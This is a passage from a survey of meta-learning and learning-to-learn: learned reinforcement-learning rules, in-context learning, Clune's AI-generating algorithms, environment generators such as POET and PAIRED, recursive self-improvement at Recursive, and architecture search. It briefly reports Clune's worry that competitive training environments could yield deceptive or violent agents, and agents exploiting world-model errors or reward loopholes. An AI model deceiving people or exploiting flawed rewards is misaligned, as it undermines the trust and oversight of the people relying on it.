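The lower line keeps the agent from giving up on actions that look bad. If an action's advantage is −1, the rule lowers its probability to about 56% of the old value, and pushes it back up if it falls further. PPO has no such push, so an agent trained with this rule keeps trying a wider range of actions than one trained with PPO.

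The upper line makes the agent cautious about actions that look extremely good. If an action's probability has already doubled, the incentive to raise it further is 0.79 with an advantage of 1, but only 0.13 with an advantage of 5. Very large advantages often come from errors in the value estimate, so it makes sense to distrust them.

The formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation, takes two lines of code and performed as well as LPO in the robot tests. Adding the other quirks of LPO's penalty to the formula didn't help. Lu and colleagues caution that LPO may have adapted to details of the PPO program they built it on.

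### Ways to search for a rule

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods that can now produce such rules. An outer loop can train a network using evolution strategies or meta-gradients. Distillation then trains a second network to imitate the first, or searches for a formula that does. Alternatively, a language model can propose rules as code and revise them based on how they perform. The paper used OpenAI's o3-mini as the language model, and the components to be learned included PPO's penalty, LPG and several optimizers for reinforcement learning.

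| Part to be learned | Network trained by an outer loop | Language-model proposals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's penalty | Better on training tasks | Better on new tasks |
| Optimizer with 8 simple inputs | Failed to learn on Ant | Best on training and new tasks |
| OPEN, an optimizer with 20 inputs | Worked | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Overfitted to training tasks | Better on new tasks |
| LPG | Worked | Not tested, for lack of a formula to start from |

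The language model needed far less experience because it proposed tens of sensible rules, while blind search over formulas may need to try tens of thousands. But its successful rules were similar to known ones. For OPEN with memory, its best proposal was nearly identical to Adam. The language model's rules also had learning rates tuned for each test environment, which gave them an advantage on new tasks.

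Distilling a network into another of the same size required no further experience in the environments and sometimes improved performance on new tasks. Distillation into formulas rarely helped and failed when there were many inputs. Goldie and colleagues ran meta-training only once per method, so small differences between methods mean little.

Researchers have since used language models to search over whole programs. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite up to five parts of a working reinforcement learning program, first one at a time and then together. Training all 230 candidates in full would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours, so they gave each candidate a short trial and fully trained only the best five, which reduced the total to about 87 GPU-hours.

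The evolved programs beat their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 84% for PPO, 32% for DQN and 40% for SAC, a rule for continuous actions such as a robot's movements. Some of the largest gains are unreliable. On one task, the average score rose from 6.8 to 965, but the three training runs behind the 965 scored 2.9, 3.9 and 2,887.

The gains also depended heavily on the starting program. On nine SAC tasks, the researchers repeated the search from strong open-source code. The median gain was 2.6%, compared with 20% on the same tasks when they started from their own simpler code. On four of the nine, the program evolved from the simpler code still scored lower than the unevolved open-source program.

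## Learning to learn inside recurrent networks and transformers

Learned optimizers and rules such as DiscoRL train a network by changing its weights. A network with memory can also learn while its weights stay fixed, by storing what it has learned in its activations, the temporary signals its neurons pass to one another.

A recurrent network carries some of these signals from one step to the next. At step $t$ it calculates

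$$s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = f_w(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $y_t$ the output, $s_t$ the memory and $w$ the weights. If the input includes feedback on earlier outputs, the memory can change in ways that improve later ones. The weights determine how it changes, so they serve as the learning algorithm. The outer loop trains the weights on many tasks and clears the memory before each new one. The inner loop consists of simply running the network.

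Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, showed that gradient descent can find such weights. Their network had to predict the values of an unknown function. At each step it received a new input and the correct answer for the previous input, but not the current answer, which it could have copied. After training on 128 quadratic functions of two variables, an LSTM with 5,373 weights could approximate a new one from about 35 examples. Such a function has six coefficients, so six exact examples would be enough in principle.

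The number of training examples per function affected how the networks learned. On a simpler family of functions, networks trained on 64 examples of each function learned a new one in about 10 examples. Those trained on 1,000 examples of each took about 50, but ended up somewhat more accurate.

### A two-armed bandit

In 2016, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Both used bandits, games with several arms that pay out with unknown probabilities. The player has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying out arms and pulling the one that seems best.

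In Wang and colleagues' simplest version, each of two arms gave a reward of 1 or 0, with the probability of a 1 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Before each pull, the network received its previous choice, the resulting reward and the number of the current pull. After 100 pulls, the researchers cleared the network's memory and started a new bandit. They trained the network on 20,000 bandits using A2C, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 more. Without the reward as an input, it did no better than chance.

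The best strategy depends only on each arm's wins and losses and on how many pulls remain. An arm's expected payout is

$$\frac{\text{wins} + 1}{\text{pulls} + 2}$$

which is 0.545 for an arm with 11 wins and 9 losses, and 0.5 for an arm that nobody has tried. With one pull left, the familiar arm is the better choice. With two pulls left, it is better to try the new arm first and keep using it only if it wins. This gives 1.106 expected wins, compared with 1.091 from using the familiar arm twice.

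Training favors behavior that approximates Bayesian inference, even though nobody programs the inference into the network. Many different bandits could have produced the same history of choices and rewards. To earn the highest average reward, the network must respond to each history with the action that works best on average across these bandits, weighted by how likely each one is. Bayesian inference calculates these weights from the history and from how common each kind of bandit is in the task distribution. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, developed this argument for memory-based meta-learning in general.

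Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether meta-trained networks match Bayes-optimal solutions on 14 small tasks where those solutions are known. The networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal solutions. The researchers could translate a network's memory into the statistics that the optimal solution tracks, such as the number of wins. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the networks also stored irrelevant details such as the order of events. Most of the tasks were simple prediction problems, and each lasted only 20 steps.

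Binz and colleagues note that no known theorem guarantees that training will find the optimal solution. Results from Duan and colleagues show that training can fall short of it. Duan and colleagues compared their networks with the Gittins index, a classical Bayesian method that is close to optimal for these bandits.

| Arms | Pulls | Reward from random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
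| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the hardest case, the network performed clearly worse than the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the index, it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore run a better algorithm than the one the outer loop had found.

A learned strategy can also exploit regularities that general methods ignore. In another of Wang and colleagues' games, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the others gave 1. An eleventh arm gave at most 1, but the amount indicated which arm gave 5. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first, although a random choice among the other ten would have given a higher average reward on that pull. Two standard bandit methods did not find this strategy. However, networks that had specialized by training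 on bandits with linked arms, where a good left arm meant a bad right one, did worse when the arms were independent.

### Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, extended the approach to a three-dimensional world with more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks. The agent, AdA, sees the world from a first-person view and has to achieve goals such as bringing two objects together. Each task has its own rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube may turn into a single purple cube when they come close to each other. Some of these rules can be hidden, so AdA has to discover them by experiment.

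AdA tries each task several times, for 10 to 40 seconds per trial. It keeps its memory when the world resets after each trial. The memory is a transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on earlier items in a sequence instead of compressing them all into one running state. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size adapted much less well.

Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from, so the team tested two ways of selecting them. The first compared AdA with an agent that did nothing, and kept a task only if the two scores suggested AdA could learn from it. The second kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most room to improve, and replaced them as better candidates appeared. Both worked far better than random selection, and the second worked best. The selected tasks became more complex as AdA improved,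 although neither method selected for complexity. Large versions of AdA also had to start by imitating a smaller trained agent. Without this step, a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million.

The team compared AdA with people on 30 new hand-designed tasks. Both improved over repeated trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's on most tasks. However, the human players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. People could also solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in AdA's training.

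The similar speed applies only to the inner loop. AdA's training took 100 billion steps, or more than a century of real-time play. Its adaptation also depended on how long it practised each task in training. Agents trained with at most six trials per task stopped improving after about 13 trials, while agents trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory kept improving for over 30 minutes.

### In-context learning in language models

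AdA's designers gave the agent repeated trials and a memory so that it would learn to adapt. Language models acquired a similar ability without being designed for it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, an OpenAI transformer with 175 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word or word fragment in ordinary text. When its input included some examples of a task, GPT-3 could often answer new cases correctly, without any change to its weights. On a set of trivia questions, its accuracy was 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several dozen.

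The likely reason is that text contains many small tasks. A page may contain a list of sums, a series of corrected spelling mistakes or words with their translations. A model that picks up the pattern from the first few items predicts the rest better, so training on enough such pages rewards learning from context. Next-word prediction then acts as an outer loop, and the documents supply the task distribution. The training goal of predicting the next observation from the earlier ones also has the same form as in the simplest case of the bandit argument.

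Brown and colleagues called in-context learning the inner loop of meta-learning, but left open whether the model learns a task or merely recognizes one from its training. Some evidence suggests it can do more than recognize tasks. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 learned numerical relations from examples about as well as Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method. When one prompt contained several such problems in a row, GPT-3 also learned to learn within that prompt: it did better on the later problems, apparently because it had adjusted its expectations to the typical numbers.

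### What transformers compute

One explanation is that transformers carry out gradient descent in their activations. The idea is easiest to follow for a linear model that predicts an answer by multiplying the input by some weights. Suppose those weights start at zero and take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on $N$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then

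$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Each example contributes its answer, weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can calculate exactly this sum. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.4, the prediction for 3 is 6. A layer of attention can produce this answer without storing the rule "multiply by two" as a weight.

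von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained a single layer of linear attention on random problems of this kind. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, and its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. Later theory refined this result. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that the best such layer performs preconditioned gradient descent, which takes larger steps in some directions than in others, and that further layers can each add another step. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a broader claim. They argued that GPT models in effect fine-tune themselves on the examples in the prompt.

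Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the small-scale results are weak evidence about real language models, because researchers had trained the small transformers only on the type of problem used in the test. The hand-built solution would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices of Meta's LLaMA-7B model to be zero, but far fewer are close to zero.

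Changing the order of the examples tests more directly whether in-context learning is gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but reordering the examples often changes a language model's answers. Shen and colleagues confirmed this with LLaMA-7B, and also found that in-context learning and gradient descent changed the model's predictions in different ways. These results rule out exact equivalence, but some layers may still do something similar to gradient steps.

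The main alternative is Bayesian. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a large model's answer as an average over the concepts that might explain the prompt, weighted by their probability. Suppose a prompt labels cheerful reviews "negative" and gloomy ones "positive". The model might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the labels being reversed, and each example might be three times as likely if they are. The probability of reversal is then 7% after four examples, 42% after six and 87% after eight. The model's behavior can therefore change quite suddenly as examples accumulate, and the paper uses this to explain the S-shaped learning curves seen in large models.

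The order of examples is a problem for this account too. If the examples are independent, exact Bayesian inference also gives the same result in any order. But order often matters in ordinary text, so a model trained on it may reasonably take order into account.

The two explanations are compatible. The Bayesian account describes the answers a well-trained model should give, and the gradient account describes a calculation that could produce them. For linear problems with normally distributed noise and weights, the Bayesian answer is the same as the ridge regression answer, which gradient descent can compute. Researchers have found that small transformers can imitate both. Neither account yet explains the full mechanism in large language models.

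### Making the gains last

In-context learning is probably the most widely used form of learning to learn, since it happens whenever someone gives a language model examples. But what the model learns disappears with the context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a static form of meta-learning because the examples never change the weights. A model can therefore learn each task quickly, but learning many tasks this way does not make it faster at learning the next one.

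Test-time training changes a model's weights during use. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applied it to ARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of colored grids and ask for the rule connecting them. The method hides one pair at a time and trains the model to predict it from the others, using rotated and mirrored copies as additional training data. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 53% of the public validation puzzles this way, and accuracy was up to six times as high as without the extra training. The method discards the weight changes after each puzzle, so, as with learning from a prompt, the gains don't carry over to the next one.

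Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) used the method in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* to replace part of a transformer's memory. Their model keeps training on a long text as it reads, storing the content in its weights. As in MAML, an outer loop chooses starting weights from which this training works well. With 3 billion parameters, the model benefited from longer texts as much as a standard transformer did, and ran 2.7 times as fast on texts of 128,000 word fragments. These weight changes, too, apply only to the text being read.

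Google's Nested Learning, which Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims to help models retain what they learn. It treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, activations change with every word, but the weights stay fixed after training. Google's test model, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at several speeds in between. The fast blocks can adapt to recent text, while the slow ones can retain useful information for longer.

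With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52% for a standard transformer trained on the same amount of text. Titans, an earlier Google design whose memory also learns during use, scored within a percentage point of Hope, so most of Hope's lead over the transformer did not depend on the additional speeds. The tests did not measure whether Hope could apply what it learned in one task to later ones over months of use without overwriting what it had already learned.

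## AI-generating algorithms and generated training environments

Each outer loop described so far improves one part of a learning system, while people design the rest and usually choose the tasks. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed automating all of this work. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start from something simple and learn everything needed to produce general AI, by which Clune means AI roughly as smart as people or smarter.

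### Clune's argument

Clune contrasts this with the "manual path", which he thinks most researchers follow without saying so. On that path, researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as kinds of memory, attention and exploration, and later combine them into one machine. His partial list of candidates has more than 50 entries. Combining them would be hard because a block may work well with only some of the others. Clune thinks the work might take a large team many years, much like the Apollo program.

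One of Clune's two arguments for the alternative comes from the history of machine learning. Programmers first tried to write computer vision systems by hand. Later they designed only the features, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012, networks that learned the whole process from data outperformed both approaches. Clune expects learned parts to replace hand-made ones in the learning process itself too.

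His other argument is that the approach has already worked once. Darwinian evolution is a simple algorithm, and it produced the human mind.

An AI-GA would rest on three pillars. The first is a search for network architectures, and by 2019 architectures found this way had beaten human designs on some image benchmarks. The second is meta-learning the learning algorithm, as in MAML or the recurrent networks that learned to solve bandit problems. The third is automatically generating training environments, including their rewards and the order in which a learner meets them. Clune considered the third pillar the hardest and least studied, and knew of no attempt to combine all three. The outer loop need not be evolution, and people would still choose some ingredients, such as the types of artificial neuron.

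Clune thought AI-GAs were somewhat more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but with "high uncertainty". His main doubt was whether enough computing power would arrive in time. He expected the manual path to produce the more useful systems in the near and medium term.

Clune also considered AI-GA research the more dangerous path. A researcher might combine the right ingredients without realizing it and set off a sudden jump in ability. The resulting AI would probably be harder to understand than one that people had built piece by piece, and its values would be harder to control. If the environments rewarded ruthless competition, as nature often does, they could produce deceptive or violent agents. He worried that large numbers of simulated creatures might suffer. He still published, arguing that society would probably pursue the fastest path anyway and should know the risks.

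### How much computation evolution used

Evolution's success shows that a simple algorithm can produce intelligence, but not that anyone can afford to repeat the process. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation all animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared (TAI stands for transformative AI). Tiny worms called nematodes are so numerous that Cotra used them as the typical ancestor:

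$$10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{operations per second} \times 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

The last factor is about 600 million years, rounded down. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had the training run that used the most computation in 2019, about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The estimate for evolution is a billion billion times larger. Cotra doubted that evolution was the best guide to how much computation AI would need and gave this estimate only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

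The total also leaves out the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, pointed out that neurons respond to their surroundings, so a simulation has to compute those too. Minecraft needs roughly 500 billion operations per second. Running one Minecraft world for the whole period would add only about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, though it could not hold anything like 10<sup>21</sup> worms. A detailed simulation of the planet could take far more computation than simulating the brains. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects critics' estimates for that case, which range from 10<sup>45</sup> to 10<sup>60</sup> operations.

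Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already given reasons to expect that evolving intelligence would take less computation. Engineers have electricity, so they don't need to evolve a metabolism. They can avoid repeating mutations that always kill, and they can select for intelligence directly, whereas much of natural selection acts on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. A simple artificial world might also test reasoning better than a realistic one. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether these advantages would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

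The uncertainty matters because the starting figure is so large. They estimate that repeating the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take a computer that performs 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest computer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>. If speeds kept growing tenfold every 6.7 years, as they recently had, computers would take a century to reach even the bottom of that range. The existence proof therefore helps AI-GAs only if researchers find large shortcuts. Clune agrees, and describes the research program as a search for what made evolution work, in a form that doesn't need a "planet-sized computer".

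### Whether evolution was lucky

Shulman and Bostrom were mainly concerned with a different gap in the argument, an observation selection effect. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Intelligent observers would still find that it had evolved on their own planet, because the other planets have no such observers. Human existence may therefore reveal little about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

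How little it reveals depends on an unsettled philosophical question. Under the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if chosen at random from all observers of some relevant type. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss that creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. Someone finds that their room is among the first ten. With self-sampling alone, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in such a room after heads but only 1% would be after tails. Adding self-indication makes tails 100 times as likely before the room number is known, because tails creates 100 times as many people, so the two effects cancel.

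The self-indication assumption strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be more observers. It would outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary, which Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge some people will find objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption, the mere fact that humans evolved is uninformative, so the case for intelligence evolving easily has to rest on other features of life's history.

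One such feature is convergence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once among human ancestors, so these other cases are evidence that the path from simple nervous systems to clever animals is not extremely hard. They are weaker evidence about how hard it is to get from clever animals to human-level intelligence, which evolved only once, or to evolve the first neurons, which all these animals inherited.

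Timing provides a further clue. The physicist Brandon Carter called an evolutionary step hard if it would be expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps in sequence within time $t$ grows roughly in proportion to $t^n$. Among planets that complete them all within the habitable period $T$, the share that finish by time $t$ is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

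Earth may stay habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, with some 1.1 billion left, so $t/T$ is 0.8. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would have been as early as Earth. With 100 steps, the share would be about two in ten billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and it is very unlikely that more than one fell in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees split. But the formula does not depend on how improbable each step was, so even one could have taken enormous luck.

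Later work has not settled the matter. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) combined the timing of several transitions in a statistical model and concluded that the transitions' expected durations probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there were no hard steps. In their account, humans appeared late because Earth's surface only gradually became suitable for the life forms that had to come first.

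If intelligence evolved partly by luck, the implications for AI depend mostly on which step needed it. An improbable origin of life would be no obstacle to engineers, who start with working computers. Luck in the evolution of brains would be more serious, because a fair estimate of the search would then have to include all the planets where brains failed to evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt list one critic's adjustment for such luck, which multiplies Cotra's total by up to a million.

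### POET

Clune's first step toward the third pillar was an algorithm that generates obstacle courses while training simulated robots to cross them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* on a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. A small neural network controls the walker's hips and knees, and a few numbers specify each course's stump height, gap width, stair size and number, and ground roughness.

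POET starts with level ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

1. **Mutation.** When a walker can handle its course, POET makes slightly altered copies of the course. It keeps a copy only if a walker from the parent course scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. Unusual courses get priority. At most 20 stay active, and the oldest drop out to make room.
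2. **Training.** Evolution strategies improve each walker on its own course.
3. **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tries every walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of it takes over.

The transfers matter because a walker can get stuck with a mediocre technique. In one run, the walker on level ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET copied it to a course with stumps, where it tripped until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to level ground, where further training raised its score to 349. The kneeling walker had reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

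Wang and colleagues tested whether the generated courses were needed by training new walkers directly on five hard courses that POET had produced and solved. A score of 230 counted as success, but the best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6. Most of the failed walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because there was a 100-point penalty for falling but none for standing still.

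A conventional curriculum did better. It began on level ground and raised the obstacles step by step toward one of POET's courses, using as much training as POET had used. It often succeeded on the easiest of three difficulty levels but fell short on the two harder ones. Without transfers, POET itself solved none of the hardest courses. In ordinary runs, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker succeeded.

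These comparisons favor POET in one respect, because the researchers chose courses that it had already solved. Nobody can expect POET to solve a particular course they give it. Each run also took about ten days on 256 processor cores, and produced only better ways to walk over stumps, gaps and rough ground. Clune noted that the format for describing courses cannot represent a door or a game of chess. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes the original as still having difficulty balancing creativity with optimization. The new version used a small neural network to generate more varied terrain, and counted a course as new if it changed which walkers did best.

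Clune hoped that searching for diversity would also produce more evolvable networks, but the evidence he gives is mixed. Networks evolved purely for novel behavior produced more varied behavior when mutated, but in a later test they did not adapt to new tasks any faster.

### Which environments are worth generating

An environment generator needs its own objective, and Clune had only tentative suggestions for one. He favored environments in which agents make progress, and in which experience from earlier environments helps them learn faster than they would from scratch. Rewarding the generator for defeating the learner doesn't work, because it can most easily do that by making the task impossible.

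PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids this by training two agents on the same mazes. The maze builder earns the difference between their scores:

$$\text{regret} \approx \text{score of the second agent} - \text{score of the learner}$$

The builder is rewarded only for mazes that the second agent can solve and the learner can't yet. It gets no reward if it walls off the goal, because both agents score 0, or if the maze is trivial, because both score 1. As the learner improves, the builder has to find harder mazes that are still solvable. The learner did better on unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes.

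But training a maze builder by reinforcement learning is slow. In 2022 Jack Parker-Holder, Minqi Jiang and colleagues replaced the trained builder with mutation in a method called ACCEL. It keeps an archive of levels with high estimated regret, makes small edits to them, and keeps the edited levels whose estimated regret is also high. It estimates regret without a second agent, from how far the learner's results exceed the learner's own predictions. ACCEL trains one generalist, while POET trains a separate specialist for each course. ACCEL produced difficult courses for the same two-legged walker with a small fraction of the training experience POET used.

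The estimates of regret may be less useful than they seemed. In 2024 Alexander Rutherford, Michael Beukman and colleagues found that on some navigation tasks, leading methods of this type did little better than choosing levels at random unless carefully tuned. A simpler score, which used much the same idea as POET's earlier filter, worked better. If the learner solves a level with probability $p$, the score is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when it succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds.

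A difficult task is not necessarily worth learning from. In *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks*, Miconi (2023) randomly generated families of tasks in which some fact, such as the location of a reward, changes from one task to the next, so an agent must learn that fact anew each time to do well. One family happened to require fetching a "key" before entering a "door", while another looked complicated but amounted to a two-armed bandit.

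### Language models as designers

In 2019 Clune called for a "Darwin Complete" way of describing environments, one that could express any possible learning environment. An early attempt, the Generative Teaching Network, used a neural network to produce training data for another network. People wouldn't recognize its images as handwriting, yet a student network learned to read handwritten digits four times faster from them than from real images. But a description that can express every environment also includes endless useless variety, and simple formulas for novelty can't distinguish a new idea from a trivial change.

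OMNI-EPIC, from Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Antoine Cully and Clune in 2024, gave both jobs to language models. One model reads descriptions of earlier tasks, including failures, and proposes a new one that should be interesting and learnable. Another writes the code for the simulated world and its rewards. A further check rejects the task if it adds too little compared with its nearest neighbors in the archive. A simulated robot then trains on the task, and the result, whether success or failure, goes into the archive to guide the next proposal. Tasks ranged from crossing moving platforms to clearing objects from a table.

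Code can in principle describe any environment a computer can run, so this comes close to what Clune had asked for. But the language models learned from human writing how to judge what is interesting, so in this respect OMNI-EPIC does not start from scratch as an AI-GA would. It is also limited by what its physics simulator can represent and what its robot can learn.

World models are networks that predict how a scene will change in response to an action, so that an agent can act inside the prediction instead of a simulator. Google DeepMind's Genie, which Clune helped to develop, learned to do this in 2024 from videos of platform games, without records of which buttons the players had pressed. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a three-dimensional world that a person or an agent can explore in real time. At its release, the worlds stayed consistent for only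 a few minutes and allowed a limited range of actions. Errors in the predicted physics are a particular problem for training, because an agent can learn to exploit them even though they don't exist outside the model.

Language models can also set tasks for themselves. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, one model both writes small programming puzzles and solves them. For example, it might write a program and an input, and then have to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer. The model receives more reward for writing puzzles that it seldom solves, but none for puzzles it never solves, so the reward again filters for difficulty. This training used no problems written by people, although the model had already been pretrained on a large body of human text and code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests was slightly above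 those of comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human examples.

Tasks that can't be checked automatically are harder to train on. R-Zero, published a few months later, had one copy of a model write mathematics questions and another answer them, and treated the most common answer to each question as correct. As the questions became harder over successive rounds, the most common answer was wrong more often, so the model increasingly trained on its own mistakes.

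### Pretraining on human data

The strongest AI systems so far did not come from an AI-GA. Their developers train a transformer to predict large amounts of human text and other data, then train it further, partly with reinforcement learning. People designed both the transformer and the update rules used to train it.

Part of this fits Clune's account. A single network with a simple training goal acquired many abilities, including in-context learning, that researchers on the manual path might have built separately. This did not require an Apollo-like effort to join dozens of blocks. Clune had also predicted that the more manual approach would lead at first.

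The third pillar fared worse. Developers did not need generated worlds to train broadly competent models, because human writing already contained a vast range of tasks and solutions. This probably also explains how they avoided most of the computation in Cotra's estimate, because the text records the results of a search that biological and cultural evolution had already carried out. Clune had mentioned using the internet as a source of tasks to speed up the third pillar. In practice, the internet replaced it, and developers used generated tasks to improve models that had already learned from people.

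### Recursive

Clune has since turned to systems that build on such models, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In 2026 he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence with Richard Socher, Tim Rocktäschel and others. Investors valued the company at $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. In its announcement, the company calls recursive self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence" and says open-ended algorithms will drive it. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better one, which then does the same. The company plans to automate AI research first and other sciences later.

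In a July press release from Amazon (2026) about a $410 million cloud-computing agreement, Recursive describes a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, checks the results and uses them to choose the next experiment. Socher summed up the reasoning as "AI is code, and AI can code." Recursive expects its advantage to compound as these loops run without people. It has reported records on three benchmarks for AI research.

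Recursive's approach keeps the open-ended search of the 2019 proposal, but where POET generated obstacle courses for a walker, Recursive wants its system to generate research questions, first about AI itself. The system also starts with AI that can already write code, which removes much of the need to develop intelligence from scratch. The founders have said little about how the system works.

In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Clune told Schlak (2026) that open-ended algorithms work much as scientists do, using each result to choose the next experiment. He compared self-improving AI to image generation a decade earlier, when the pictures were poor but about to improve quickly. He thought solutions to all the main obstacles already existed but needed refinement. He put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

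The computer scientist Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, was more doubtful. Yang told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve, and that the systems don't yet judge their own results well enough. A walker's score shows at once whether a change helped, but a research system that can't distinguish good ideas from bad ones may stall after its first round.

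## Automated search for architectures and programs, and what nested loops cost

The surest way to judge an idea for improving AI is to try it, which often means training a network. An outer loop may have to train thousands of networks. Neural architecture search, the most studied of Clune's three pillars, shows how much computation this can take. An architecture is a network's structure, including its layers and the connections among them.

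### Networks that design networks

Google researchers started the modern wave of this work. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small LSTM, called the controller, to design image classifiers. For each layer, the controller chose the number and size of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) and which earlier layers to connect to. The system then trained this "child" network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images not used in training. That accuracy determined the controller's reward, and reinforcement learning made the choices that produced accurate networks more likely.

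The system trained 12,800 child networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, reports that the search took two weeks, while an earlier survey, *AutoML* (2019), reports 28 days. The best child network had an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to each layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. A comparable human design had reached 3.74%, and a more efficient version of that design had reached 3.46%.

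Later searches left less to the outer loop. In NASNet, a widely used scheme, people fix the overall network as a stack of repeated modules, or cells, and the search designs only two types of cell. Each cell combines its inputs in five steps, using operations from a short list. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used evolution to search for these cells. Its algorithm kept a population of 100 networks. In each cycle, it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate of these with a small random change, trained the copy, and removed the oldest network from the population.

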